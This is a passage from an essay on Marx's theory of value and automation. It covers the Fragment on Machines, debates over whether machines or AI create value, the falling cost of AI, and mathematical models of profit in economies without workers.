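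### Whether owners can refuse profit

The co-founders' pledge changes where the money goes after the company has made it, as the mill owner does when he spends his profits on good works. If a founder donates shares to a charity, the charity receives the dividends, and the company has the same reasons as before to make money. The same applies to the block of 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund.

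To refuse profit itself, a company has to choose a less lucrative option, such as holding back a product. Anthropic's directors have more legal room to do this than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this status requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. 凤凰网 adds that the status protects the board from lawsuits by investors who object to a decision made for safety.

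Marx's mill owner was also legally free to pay higher wages, but he lacked the profit margin to do so. A company that depends on investors for new money has a similar problem. Axios expected that Anthropic's legal status could lead some investors to value its shares at less. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for computers and staff, which rivals with fewer scruples can then buy and hire instead.

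Such arrangements have a short and mostly discouraging record. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on the only three companies that have put guardians of a mission above their investors. The arrangement failed at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and broke down once at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, nearly all the employees had threatened to leave and Altman was back. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make the staff stay, and the company would have been worth little without them.

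Anthropic, the third company, has yet to face a comparable test. Three cases are too few to show that refusal is impossible, and the Factory Acts suggest that it is easiest when a law binds every company. Directors who hold back a profitable product on their own risk losing customers to a rival that sells one, and they would lose much less if their rivals had to hold back too.

### Where the law requires a person

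A shareholder does not have to be a person. Companies, trusts and funds all own shares in companies, so a dividend may pass through many organisations before it reaches a person who can spend it. It may never reach one, because a fund can reinvest everything it receives. A charitable trust can hold wealth for a purpose, such as medical research, without any named person having a right to the income.

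The law is stricter about who makes decisions. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires every company director to be a human being. It also bars a company from voting its own shares, whether it holds them directly or through a subsidiary it controls, so a parent and its subsidiary cannot escape human shareholders simply by electing each other's boards. A trust needs a trustee, and if the trustee is a company, that company has directors of its own. These rules hold only as long as a state enforces them.

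Under present law, it is easier to do without a person who receives the income than without a person who makes the decisions. One might expect the reverse from volume III, where Marx described owners who leave management to others and only collect dividends. But the legal requirement is weak. A director who approved whatever a computer system recommended would still meet it by being a natural person, although shareholders might sue for neglect of duty.

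## The "Fragment on Machines" and Marx's later correction of it

Marx came closest to describing production without workers in some twenty pages of his notebooks from early 1858. Readers call these pages the "Fragment on Machines", a name that *Marx against Marx* (Spence, 2019) traces to Renato Solmi's Italian translation, published in the journal *Quaderni Rossi* in 1964. In the Fragment, Marx predicted that automation would cause production for exchange to break down. He never repeated the prediction in *Capital*, where he wrote about machinery at much greater length and with examples from named English industries.

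### From tools to overseers

A worker with a hand tool supplies the skill and strength himself. Marx writes that in a factory with a connected system of machines, the machine has the skill and strength, and the workers are "merely its conscious linkages". In a cotton mill, for example, self-acting mules draw out and twist the thread, while people tie the broken ends and keep the machines running.

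Engineers have built mechanics and chemistry into these machines, and the mill workers don't need to understand either. The owner pays for the machine but not for the centuries of science behind it, which Marx says capital appropriates "free of charge".

As machinery improves, output depends less on how long people work and more on the state of science and how well industry applies it. The worker "steps to the side" of production and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Marx describes railways, telegraphs and self-acting mules as knowledge in material form. He says their growth indicates how far society's knowledge has become a direct force of production, and how far the "general intellect" controls the conditions of social life.

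Marx then predicts that once most wealth no longer comes from direct labour, labour time "must cease to be its measure" and production based on exchange value will break down. He calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it pushes labour time towards a minimum while keeping labour time as the only measure and source of wealth. He expects workers to take over their own surplus labour, shorten the working day and use the free time for art and science. He quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

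Even here, Marx calls direct labour "indispensable", though subordinate, and says that wealth becomes only "relatively" independent of labour time. He also does not think that machines create new value. A few pages before the prediction, he attacks the economist Lord Lauderdale for treating fixed capital (machines and buildings that last through many rounds of production) as an independent source of value. He answers with the socialist Thomas Hodgskin's remark that the builder of a road may share in its users' profits, but the road cannot.

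### The British origins of "general intellect"

Marx used the phrase "general intellect" only once, in English. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli, 2019) traces it to British debates of the 1820s about machinery and education.

In 1824 the industrialist and socialist Robert Owen wrote to *The Times* about the rapid progress of the human mind. The "March of Intellect" became a campaign to educate the poor, partly in response to machines that were putting them out of work. In 1828 the *London Magazine* reported that cheaper ways of teaching people to read had improved the "general intellect of the country", and that people could now see how bad its laws were. In the same year the cartoonist William Heath drew a giant automaton with a steam engine for a belly and books for a head, sweeping away clerks and clergy. The cartoon was part of a series that the Tories had commissioned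 to mock the campaign.

Pasquinelli thinks Marx found the idea in *An Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* (1824) by the socialist William Thompson. Thompson thought the general intellect belonged to the whole community and that men stunted it by keeping their knowledge from women. He also argued that knowledge could be detached from labour and turned against it, as in factories that reduced workers to "drilled automata".

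Marx quotes Thompson's argument about detached knowledge in a footnote to *Capital*, so he knew the book. But the phrase was common enough that he may not have had Thompson in mind when he used it in 1858. The similarity between their arguments is better evidence of influence than the two-word phrase they share.

### Heinrich's four objections

Heinrich divides Marx's prediction into four inferences and argues that each fails, mainly because Marx had not yet separated abstract labour from particular kinds of work.

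Marx observes that machines are displacing direct labour and assumes that this will continue without limit. Heinrich replies that a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. This objection is the weakest of the four. Machines can keep getting cheaper, so their cost may slow automation but need not stop it.

Marx then infers that labour is no longer the great source of wealth. Heinrich points out that "wealth" could mean either useful things or value. Labour was never the only source of useful things, since fertile soil contributes too, but it remains the only source of value by Marx's own definition.

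Suppose a shirt used to take five hours to make. An automated mill now makes it with six minutes of a worker tending the machines, and uses up materials and machinery that took other workers 24 minutes to produce. The shirt's value has fallen from five hours to half an hour, and tending the machines accounts for only a fifth of that, but the whole half-hour is still labour time.

Marx next infers that labour time stops being the measure of wealth. Heinrich answers that the time an individual worker spends never was the measure of value. For example, power looms halved the value that a hand-loom weaver produced in an hour. Heinrich's answer is a little unfair to Marx, who wrote in the Fragment of the "mass of direct labour time", which sounds like society's total rather than one person's hours.

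Finally, Marx concludes that production based on exchange value breaks down. Heinrich finds no argument in the text for why difficulty in measuring value would cause this, and it is hard to think of one. A shirt-maker has to know what his shirts cost him and what they sell for, but he has never needed to know how many hours of social labour they contain.

Heinrich explains this last leap by when Marx was writing. A world economic crisis had begun in 1857, and Marx expected it to lead to revolution and feared he would finish his book too late. The crisis soon passed, and capitalism came out of it stronger. In *"Capital" after MEGA* (2016), Heinrich adds that Marx's theory of crisis continued to change, and that in the 1870s he questioned conclusions he had reached earlier.

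Spence points out that Marx was also writing newspaper articles in those months that attributed the crisis to trade, money and debt. Spence infers that the Fragment was a private thought experiment, in which Marx pushed the idea of fixed capital as far as it would go. This is compatible with Heinrich's explanation, because someone who hoped for a collapse could easily write down a weak argument for one in a private notebook.

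### Quesnay's riddle

By 1867 Marx had a better account of why firms cut labour time. It relies on relative surplus value, the surplus that employers gain when workers need less time to produce the equivalent of their wages. In Marx's example of a twelve-hour day, six hours cover the wage and six go to the employer. If food and clothing then take half as much labour to produce, three hours cover the wage and nine go to the employer. The working day is the same length, and the worker can still buy the same things.

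François Quesnay, an eighteenth-century French economist, challenged his opponents to explain why producers who care only about exchange value keep trying to lower the exchange value of their products. Marx answers that producers care only about the surplus value they can realize by selling the product, and that the same improvements in production make goods cheaper and raise the surplus.

The table shows how this works for one worker's daily output, with figures adapted from an example in *Capital*. Each article uses sixpence worth of materials, and a shilling is twelve pence.

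| Stage | Articles a day | Price of each | Sales | Materials | Wage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 3s | 3s |
| One firm doubles its output | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 3s | 5s |
| Its rivals copy the method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 3s | 3s |
| Cheaper goods bring wages down | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 2s 6d | 3s 6d |

As on Postone's treadmill, the first firm's extra 2 shillings disappear once its rivals copy the method. But if workers buy the article, their cost of living falls, and wages can fall with it. Every employer then gains a little, including those in industries where nothing has changed. No employer has to intend this, because each is only trying to get ahead of the others.

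The "moving contradiction" of 1858 had thus become an ordinary way to make a profit. On this account, machines save labour "per commodity, not per day", as *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) puts it. Marx had already complained in the Fragment that the most developed machinery forces people to work longer than they did with the crudest tools.

Heinrich calls the answer to Quesnay an implicit critique of the Fragment, which Marx never mentioned in *Capital*. Heinrich also overstates how complete the correction was. In chapter 15 of *Capital Volume One*, Marx compares 24 workers, who each give one hour of surplus labour in a twelve-hour day, with two workers who use machinery. The 24 provide 24 hours of surplus labour. The two work only 24 hours in total, so they could provide as much surplus labour only if they lived on nothing.

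So a higher surplus from each worker can make up for the loss of workers only up to a point. Marx still calls this a contradiction in the use of machinery, but he draws a much more modest conclusion from it, that employers will try to lengthen the working day.

### Knowledge in machines and in people

Many later readers were more interested in the general intellect than in the collapse. Spence thinks they mistook the subject of the passage. Marx was writing about fixed capital, and knowledge interested him only so far as machines absorb it. Every society has general knowledge, so in Spence's view the new element was machinery that could use so much of it. He adds that Marx used "force of production" loosely in these notebooks, for labour, science and industry, so applying the phrase to knowledge doesn't mark it as especially important.

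Spence is right about the emphasis, since the sentence about the general intellect begins with the "development of fixed capital". But he is wrong to say that Marx ignored sales. Marx writes that if capital succeeds too well in saving labour, it "suffers from surplus production", and work stops because capital cannot realize the surplus. This is a crisis of unsold goods, similar to the one Marx was describing in his newspaper articles.

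The Italian philosopher Antonio Negri did most to make the passage famous, in a 1978 Paris seminar that became his book *Marx Beyond Marx*. According to *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), Negri saw the general intellect as both a force inside machines and a living capacity of people working together. He thought capital captured the value it produced.

Paolo Virno, another Italian philosopher, took a similar view. Kuhar (2025), in *Veliki jezikovni modeli in obči intelekt*, explains that Virno's general intellect includes imagination, ethical inclinations and language games as well as formal knowledge, and that he thought some of these abilities could not be built into machines. Nurses handing over a ward, for instance, rely on knowing what to mention and whose judgement to trust.

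If Negri and Virno are right, the growth of the general intellect leads to almost the opposite of a decoupled economy. Capital becomes more dependent on people, because the knowledge it needs exists only in their cooperation.

The text gives them some support. Near the end of the passage, Marx writes that free time turns people into different and more capable producers, and that in this sense the fixed capital is "man himself". But he is describing people who have already won their free time. When he describes a factory under capitalism, the knowledge is in the machine, and the worker faces it as an alien power.

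Virno knew that he and others were adapting the passage. In 1990 he compared Marxists who cite it to the hero of a western who quotes the Old Testament when he is in trouble. Readers had used it in the 1960s to question the neutrality of science in industry, and in the 1970s to criticise the ideology of labour in state socialism.

Pasquinelli argues that the "collective worker" replaces the general intellect in *Capital*. Marx uses the term for everyone in a workshop and the way they divide up the work. He had learned from Charles Babbage, the designer of calculating engines, that a new machine copies an existing division of labour. Pasquinelli therefore locates the source of a machine's intelligence in the people whose tasks it imitates.

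Pasquinelli also thinks Marx had a political motive for the change. He argues that praise of mental labour tended to favour gifted inventors over the mass of workers, and that education was a cause for the whole nation rather than for one class. Marques (2022), in *Intelecto geral*, finds this explanation problematic and agrees with Heinrich that Marx dropped the idea because he had found a better theory. Heinrich's explanation has more evidence, since Marx published the better theory in *Capital*, while Pasquinelli quotes no passage in which Marx states the political motive.

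### A widening gap without a collapse

Postone defended the passage differently, in the same 1993 book as his treadmill argument. In that argument, rising productivity yields more goods from an hour's work but no more value. Postone argued that a gap therefore opens between the lives people could lead with existing technology and the lives they lead while they have to sell their time.

If one hour of work a day became enough to supply everyone's needs, the eight-hour day could still continue, because people who lived on wages would still need jobs and firms would still want surplus labour. Postone thought labour time would remain the measure of wealth as long as capitalism lasted, however absurd a measure it became. On his reading, automation makes a different society possible, but people still have to bring it about.

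Postone's version agrees with Marx's remark that the workers themselves must take over their surplus labour, and it avoids Heinrich's objection that nothing in the argument leads to collapse. But it fits badly with Marx's flat statement that production based on exchange value breaks down. It is sounder than the original but predicts much less, because it is compatible with capitalism lasting for any length of time.

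Bellofiore, Starosta and Thomas (2013), in *In Marx's Laboratory*, recommend reading the notebooks in the light of *Capital*. On that reading, we can keep Marx's description of the factory, where machines absorb skill and science and the individual worker's skill shrinks beside them, because he repeated it in 1867. We can also keep his point that automation could free people's time. But his claim that labour time stops measuring value does not hold within his own theory, and without it the collapse he predicted has no cause.

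### The passage applied to machine learning

Recent readings that apply the Fragment to AI are most convincing when they rely on its description of machinery. Kuhar follows the text closely in arguing that large language models embody the general intellect in data sets, algorithms and statistical models, as machines did in Marx's day. Developers trained these models on the writing of a vast number of people, mostly without paying them, which is a good example of capital appropriating knowledge free of charge. PESA Agora's *Fragment on the Machines*, written in the voice of an imaginary "AI Marx", similarly says that the general intellect "has been digitised" and asks who owns it.

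Marx's account of how machines are invented fits language models less closely. He thought that most machinery came from dividing a job into steps so simple that a mechanism could take them over. Developers of a language model can start from finished texts without knowing the steps anyone took to write them.

That is a problem for Virno, who counted language games as part of a general intellect that machines could not fully absorb. Kuhar lists conversation, translation and programming among the tasks that language models already perform. Peters (2025), in *AIMarx as Neo-Autonomist Research Programme*, still builds on the tradition of Negri and Virno, but says that the result "doesn't need Marx's blessing" as long as it is useful. Such a programme has to be judged by its forecasts, whether or not it agrees with what Marx wrote in 1858.

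*Personal Data as a Human Right* credits Marx with anticipating that the general intellect in machinery would replace direct labour as the principal source of wealth, and finds that this describes AI with "notable accuracy". The description may be accurate if wealth means useful things. But Marx also inferred from this change that production for exchange would break down, whereas companies now routinely sell access to AI models.

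*Marx's technosphere and the AI powered transition to postcapitalism* (2026) goes further and calls the Fragment a "concrete utopia" that AI now makes achievable through bold reforms. It claims that the passage contains no class conflict and describes a gradual change. But Marx does mention the workers' struggle against machinery in the passage. He also writes that capital tends to turn any time it saves into more surplus labour, and that this ends only when workers take over that surplus labour. Better AI would therefore not by itself shorten anyone's working day.

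Marx assumed that people would still watch the machines. Software that monitors a production line and corrects its faults can take over much of the watchman's job, a case Marx does not discuss in the Fragment. His reply to Lauderdale implies that such software would add no new value, however much work it did, but that reply assumes that only human labour creates value.

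## The argument that only human labour creates value

In Marx's theory, an economy without workers would create no new value, however much it produced. This conclusion depends on his claim that a machine adds no more value to its product than it loses through wear.

### What a machine passes on

Suppose a machine costs £10,000 and makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out. On Marx's account, it passes £1 of its value to each piece. If it lasted for 20,000 pieces, it would pass on 50p to each, and the total would still be £10,000.

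Marx writes that once a firm has covered a machine's wear and fuel, the machine does the rest of its work free, as natural forces do. Wind and rivers help to produce useful things, but they pass on no value because nobody made them. As a machine gets cheaper to build, it gets closer to passing on no value too. If engineers could build the £10,000 machine for £100, it would still make 10,000 pieces but would pass on only a penny to each.

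### When a firm buys a machine

Suppose a worker without the machine needs an hour to make each piece, and an hour of labour adds £2 of value. Making 10,000 pieces by hand then takes 10,000 hours. The machine's value of £10,000 represents 5,000 hours of labour, so if it needs no fuel and nobody to tend it, using it to make the same pieces saves 5,000 hours.

But the firm pays wages, which are less than the value its workers add. At £1.50 an hour, the work costs £15,000 by hand, and the firm saves £5,000 by buying the machine. At 80p an hour, the work costs only £8,000 by hand. The firm then keeps its workers, even though the machine would do the job with half the labour. It buys the machine only if

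cost of the machine ÷ number of pieces it makes < wages saved on each piece

Low wages therefore slow automation. Marx reports that Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but English employers did not use it because they paid their stone-breakers so little. Women still hauled some English canal boats because they cost less than horses. Laws could speed up automation. Mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament banned women and children under ten from the mines.

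Marx also noticed that automation in one industry can slow automation in others. Workers who lose their jobs to machines look for work in other industries, and wages there may fall so low that machines would cost more than the labour they replace.

The rule compares two costs, so a firm can use it without knowing Marx's theory. Firms that follow it provide no evidence about whether machines create value.

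The rule also applies to AI, whose cost is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

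If the cost of automating a clerk's work fell at that rate, a pay cut would not protect her job for long. Halving her wage would give her about three more months before AI became cheaper, and cutting it by 90 per cent would give her about eleven. She could not accept many such cuts, because she has to live on her wage.

That calculation probably exaggerates the speed. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They also find that the fall in cost slows, to about 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches a given score. At that rate, halving the clerk's wage would gain her more than five months. Her employer may also have to pay someone to check the AI's work. If a colleague who earns £30 an hour spends two minutes checking each answer, the answer costs at least £1, however cheap the AI becomes.

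### Why labour might be different

Marx's account of machines has an obvious gap. He says that a machine cannot add more than its own value, because that value depends on what it took to build the machine. The value of labour-power likewise depends on what it takes to feed and house the worker, yet he says that workers add more than that. *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ross, 2023) quotes a critic, Gil Schaeffer, who complained that Marx uses one accounting rule for machines and another for workers.

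On the value-form reading, human labour differs from the work of machines because value is a relation between people who work for one another. A baker bakes for strangers and does not know whether her work was wanted until they buy the bread. She spends the money on a plumber, who also works for strangers. Exchange makes their hours of work comparable, and value is what those hours have in common. The baker's oven takes no part in this relation because it does not work in return for anyone else's work.

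This is consistent, but it makes the claim true by definition. An oven creates no value because "value" here means something only human labour can create. We cannot infer from this definition whether the owner of an automatic bakery would still make money after every baker and plumber had lost their job.

In *En letras de sangre y fuego*, the philosopher George Caffentzis instead traces value to the worker's ability to refuse work. He starts from the abstract machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which follows a list of instructions and can carry out any calculation a person could do by rule. Caffentzis infers that a machine could in principle do any repeatable work, clerical or manual. If labour created value through something it does, a machine doing the same thing would create value too. He considers this absurd on Marx's theory and concludes that value must come from the worker's power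 not to work. His model is Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who declines work by saying he would prefer not to.

The argument from the power to refuse work assumes that machines cannot create value, which is the point in dispute. It also fails to explain why only human beings create value when they do agree to work. Wright (2021) argues in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* that the power to refuse explains only why value sometimes fails to appear. He adds that machines stop too, when they break down or a safety device cuts in. That comparison is weaker, because higher pay will not get a broken machine running again. The power to refuse does help explain how workers and employers divide the product, since workers who can strike can bargain.

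### Wright's taxi driver and Ross's reply

Ian Wright's own answer is about what people can do. He imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box, whom the company then replaces with a robot. The robot drives the same way and costs as much to make and maintain as the driver earned. Profits stay the same, so the robot seems to create as much surplus value as the driver did.

Wright thinks the test is too short. Suppose customers start wanting restaurant meals delivered. Human drivers notice and deliver food between fares, while the robots continue as before. He concludes that Marx's theory explains changes in profit rather than its level. He thinks only people can cause such changes, because in any job they can work harder or find a better method.

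This gives up much of what Marx claimed. Wright accepts that robots can keep profits at their existing level for a time, but in Marx's theory an economy stops producing surplus value as soon as the last worker leaves. Wright's example is also dated, since a taxi company can now ask a language model to look for new kinds of business. He accepts that future machines may acquire the powers he has in mind. He calls such machines "hybrid capital" and expects them to produce surplus value until they become obsolete.

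Ross objects that Wright confuses producing more with making more profit. Albert Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time while working at a patent office. The theory later transformed production, but nobody had hired him to devise it, so on Ross's reading of Marx it was not a source of profit.

Ross's own explanation relies on competition. If a robot made goods worth more than it cost, investors would order more of them until the goods sold for no more than the robot had cost, leaving its owner no profit. Ross also considers a robot that works ten hours a day, spending four maintaining and reproducing itself and six making widgets. He argues that the price of widgets would fall to zero, so the owner would have plenty of widgets but no profit from selling them.

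Competition explains why the advantage of a new machine is temporary, but it need not remove all profit. In volume III of *Capital*, competition leaves every firm with the average rate of profit, including a firm with no workers. Widgets would become free only if everything the robots needed was also free. If someone owned the copper mine that supplied the robots' wiring, the price of widgets would have to cover the copper, and the mine owner would have an income.

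Ross still has to explain why competition for workers does not raise wages until they absorb the whole surplus. He answers that capitalists control the means of production, so people who own only their labour-power have to sell it on unequal terms. This explains profit by ownership, without relying on any special quality of human labour.

### Horses and slaves

A horse that eats the crop from three acres and ploughs thirty helps produce more than it eats, yet Marx counts it as constant capital, like the plough. Cockshott and Renaud (2016), who compare his view of animals' work with Adam Smith's, stress that this work is not universal. A horse can plough, but it can't weave cloth or keep accounts. This limit distinguishes horses from people, but a machine that could do any job would not have it.

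It also does not exclude slaves, who can do whatever hired workers can. Marx's chapter on machinery suggests that slaves produce surplus value, although Ross says that on Marx's theory they do not. Marx writes that after the cotton gin was invented in 1793, one Black woman, presumably enslaved, could clean 100 pounds of cotton a day. He says the cotton then contained "more unpaid labour" and sold at a greater profit.

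If slaves can produce surplus value, workers do not have to sell their own labour-power to produce it. If slaves can't, then when an enslaved worker and a hired worker do the same job side by side, only the hired worker can produce surplus value, and the only reason is their different legal status.

### What the mathematics shows about steel

In 1963 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a result that seemed to settle the matter in labour's favour. Yoshihara (2014), in *A Progressive Report on Marxian Economic Theory*, sets it out as the Fundamental Marxian Theorem. The rate of profit is positive if, and only if, the goods that a worker consumes for each day's work take less than a day's labour to produce:

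π > 0 ⇔ vb < 1

Here π is the rate of profit, b is the worker's daily basket of goods, and v is the labour needed, directly and indirectly, to produce one unit of each good. The difference between vb and 1 is surplus labour.

Suppose an economy produces only steel and corn, and each worker eats one sack of corn a day. Making 10 tons of steel takes 2 tons of steel and eight days' work, so each net ton takes one day. Growing ten sacks of corn takes 1 ton of steel and five days' work, or six days including the day needed to make the steel. A worker's daily sack therefore takes 0.6 of a day to produce, which leaves 0.4 of a day as surplus labour.

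But the same calculation also works in steel. Half of the ten sacks feed the people who grew them, so 1 ton of steel yields five spare sacks, and each spare sack takes 0.2 tons of steel to produce. Making ten tons of steel uses 2 tons directly, plus another 1.6 tons to produce the eight sacks that feed the steelworkers, so each ton of steel takes only 0.36 tons of steel to produce. By the same reasoning, steel yields a surplus and someone is "exploiting" it.

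| | Workers eat 1 sack a day | Workers eat 1⅔ sacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed to sustain a day's labour | 0.6 days | 1 day |
| Steel needed to produce a ton of steel | 0.36 tons | 1 ton |
| Corn needed to produce a sack of corn | 0.6 sacks | 1 sack |
| Rate of profit | 49% | 0% |

When workers eat more, the surpluses of labour, steel and corn all disappear at the same point, and profit disappears with them. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis proved the general result in 1981, as did John Roemer a year later. It is known as the Generalized Commodity Exploitation Theorem. For any basic commodity k, meaning one that goes directly or indirectly into producing everything else:

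π > 0 ⇔ cₖ < 1

Here cₖ is the amount of k needed, directly and indirectly, to produce one unit of k, including the k that goes into the workers' food.

Yoshihara concludes that Okishio's theorem may show only that the economy is productive, meaning that it makes more than it uses up. Bowles and Gintis showed that the equations give no reason to prefer labour to steel as the source of value, though they did not prove that steel creates it. Anyone who prefers labour therefore needs some other reason.

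Caffentzis replies that such models treat labour as one more commodity, whereas for Marx the commodity is labour-power and labour itself has no value. This is a fair account of Marx, but it does not show that the profit in the example comes from labour.

Yoshihara and Veneziani offer a better reply in *Exploitation of Labour and Exploitation of Commodities* (2011). They measure what workers get back by their share of national income. If wages buy 60 per cent of what is produced after replacing used-up materials, workers who give 100 days of labour get the equivalent of 60 back. On this definition, employed workers are exploited exactly when profits are positive. The same is not true of steel, because an owner can supply steel and get no income for it even when profits are zero.

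This restores a special connection between labour and profit, but the model assumes that nothing can be produced without labour. The model therefore does not apply to an economy in which machines do all the work.

### Roemer on ownership

Roemer instead concluded that what matters is who owns the means of production, and that one can describe exploitation without measuring labour. In his account, which Yoshihara sets out, a group is exploited if three conditions hold: (1) its members would be better off if they left society, taking an equal share per head of its productive assets; (2) everyone else would be worse off if they, rather than the group, left on the same terms; and (3) everyone else would be worse off if the group left with only what it already owns.

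Suppose that one of ten people owns all the machines and the other nine work for wages. If the nine took nine-tenths of the machines, they could keep everything they produced, and the owner would be worse off with the remaining tenth. He would also be worse off if the nine left with nothing, because his machines would stand idle. All three conditions hold, so he exploits them.

If the machines run themselves, the nine have no jobs. They would still be better off with nine-tenths of the machines, but the owner would lose nothing if they left with nothing. The last condition therefore fails, and they are no longer exploited. On Roemer's view this hardly improves their position, because he thought the real injustice was the unequal ownership, which has not changed.

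The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis disagrees with Roemer about what exploitation is. He defines economic exploitation as using someone's weaker economic position to appropriate the fruits of their labour. The owner of the only well in a district, for example, can make thirsty neighbours work for him in return for water. But if he had robots, he would have no use for his neighbours' labour, so by this definition he would not be exploiting them, even though they would still be thirsty.

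With Roemer's approach, we can therefore describe what is wrong with a society in which a few people own all the robots, without settling whether robots create value. We can't use it to work out whether the owners would make a profit, or how much.

### An artificial worker

If an artificial worker could do everything a person does at work, including inventing new methods and refusing orders, whether it created value would depend on which reason one accepts for saying that machines do not. In most cases, it would also depend on the worker's legal status.

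| Reason for excluding machines | A firm owns the artificial worker | It sells its own labour |
|---|---|---|
| Value is a relation between people who work for one another | Creates no value | Creates no value, if only humans count as people |
| Workers can refuse (Caffentzis) | Unclear | Creates value |
| Humans have unique powers (Wright) | Creates value | Creates value |
| Machines are themselves commodities (Ross) | Creates no value | Creates value |

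Caffentzis also says that machines cannot create value because they already are values. This makes the case of an artificial worker owned by a firm unclear, since it could refuse to work but would also have a price. If the law let it sell its own labour-power, keep its wages and buy its own electricity, it would become what the media scholar Atle Mikkola Kjøsen calls a machine proletarian. The only remaining reason to deny that it creates value would be that it isn't human.

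Suppose a firm frees its artificial workers and then hires them back for wages equal to what it used to spend on buying and running them. The firm makes the same goods as before, with the same costs and the same profit. In Marx's accounts, however, the money has moved from constant to variable capital, and on Ross's reasoning the workers now create value when they created none before. A forecast of what such workers could produce, or of what their owners could earn, therefore cannot be based on whether they create value in Marx's sense.

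## Mathematical models of profit without workers

In *Late Capitalism*, published in the early 1970s, the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel based a forecast about profit on Marx's theory of value. He argued that automation shrinks total surplus value by removing the workers who produce it. Once industry and agriculture had no workers left, he reasoned, automated firms could no longer draw on the surplus value of firms that employ people. Mandel called this the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism and concluded that automation could never extend to all production under capitalism.

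### Moving the workers into software

Morris-Suzuki (1984), in *Robots and Capitalism*, accepted this limit but thought capitalism could avoid reaching it for a long time. The number of robots in Japan had grown from about 3,000 in 1978 to over 19,000 in 1982, while profits held roughly steady. To explain this, she described a skilled spray painter who guides a robot's arm through a job that the robot can then repeat without him. The painter's knowledge has become software, which a firm can own and sell separately from the painter and the machine. As robots take over making goods, she argued, surplus value comes increasingly from the people who write software and design new products.

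This source of profit shrinks quickly, because software never wears out. A program that took 1,000 hours to write adds ten hours of labour to each car if 100 are made, but only 3.6 seconds if a million are made. Once rivals have similar programs, the price of the cars falls and the profit disappears. Firms therefore have to keep inventing new products and methods, in what Morris-Suzuki called a perpetual innovation economy.

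Mandel had rejected this solution because he thought the factory hierarchy would collapse if capital turned all workers into scientists. Morris-Suzuki replied that most of the new knowledge workers would have little in common with scientists. She described architects whose software only let them rearrange ready-made parts of buildings on a screen. But she expected machines to take over innovation too, so in her view Mandel's limit "recedes, but does not disappear".

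The economist Ian Steedman replied in 1985 that there was no such limit. He imagined an economy that makes software, hardware and one consumer good, and employs people only to write software. The workers receive half of the consumer good as wages, and the owners earn a 13.3 per cent rate of profit. Steedman then automated the software industry as well. Surplus value fell to zero, but the rate of profit rose to 31.7 per cent. The economy still produces one unit of the consumer good after replacing what it uses up, and the owners now also get the half that used to go to the workers.

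Steedman assumed that each round of production uses up its software, which avoids Morris-Suzuki's point about copying. But free copying would not restore the limit. In his example, 3 units of software and 5 of hardware make 8 units of hardware. If the software were free, the only cost would be the 5 units of hardware, and the hardware's owners would make a profit of 60 per cent. Firms that own something rivals cannot copy therefore gain from copying, even though it ruins firms that sell software.

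### Computers that make computers

Steedman's argument goes back to 1898, when the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined machines that run on natural forces and build other machines without human help. Pack (1983), in *The Theoretical Genesis of Capital Using a Commodity Theory of Value*, turned this into a simple example. An economy with no workers has 56 computers, which produce more computers, gold and wheat, and wear out after one period. The table sets the price of a computer at 1.

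| Industry | Computers used | Output | Price per unit | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 28 | 56 computers | 1 | 56 |
| Gold | 16 | 48 units | 2/3 | 32 |
| Wheat | 12 | 8 units | 3 | 24 |

The computer industry turns 28 computers into 56, so it makes a profit of 100 per cent whatever a computer costs. Nobody will put computers into gold or wheat for a lower rate of profit. The 16 computers in the gold industry must therefore bring in the value of 32, which makes the price of a unit of gold 32 ÷ 48, or 2/3 of a computer. By the same reasoning, a unit of wheat costs 24 ÷ 8, or 3 computers. At the end of the period the owners have 56 new computers to replace the old ones, and they can consume all the gold and wheat, which are together worth 56 computers, the whole profit.

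The labour values in this economy are all zero. Making a computer takes half a computer and no labour, so a computer's value must equal half its own value, which is possible only if that value is zero. This holds even if people built the first computers, because Marx measured value by the labour needed to reproduce a thing now. His formula for the rate of profit therefore gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, although the rate calculated from prices is 100 per cent.

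Dmitriev had worked out when such an economy makes a profit. If making one machine uses up *n* machines, directly and indirectly, and takes *t* periods, the rate of profit *r* satisfies

n × (1 + r)ᵗ = 1

If each new machine uses up half of an old one (*n* = 0.5) and takes one period to make (*t* = 1), the rate of profit *r* is 100 per cent. If it takes two periods, *r* falls to 41 per cent. If it takes one period but uses up 0.8 of an old machine, *r* is 25 per cent, and if it uses up a whole one, there is no profit. Profit therefore requires that each new machine use up less than one old machine. Bowles and Gintis later proved the same condition for steel, except that theirs also counted the workers' food.

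The French commentator Henri Denis called Dmitriev's hypothesis stupid and compared it to supposing that hens had teeth. He argued that production requires someone to organise it consciously and intelligently. Pack answers that the hypothesis is a thought experiment, like Schrödinger's cat, and can test a theory even if no such society ever exists. Denis's objection is a reason to doubt that machines could run an economy, but it doesn't affect what the machines' owners would earn if machines did run one.

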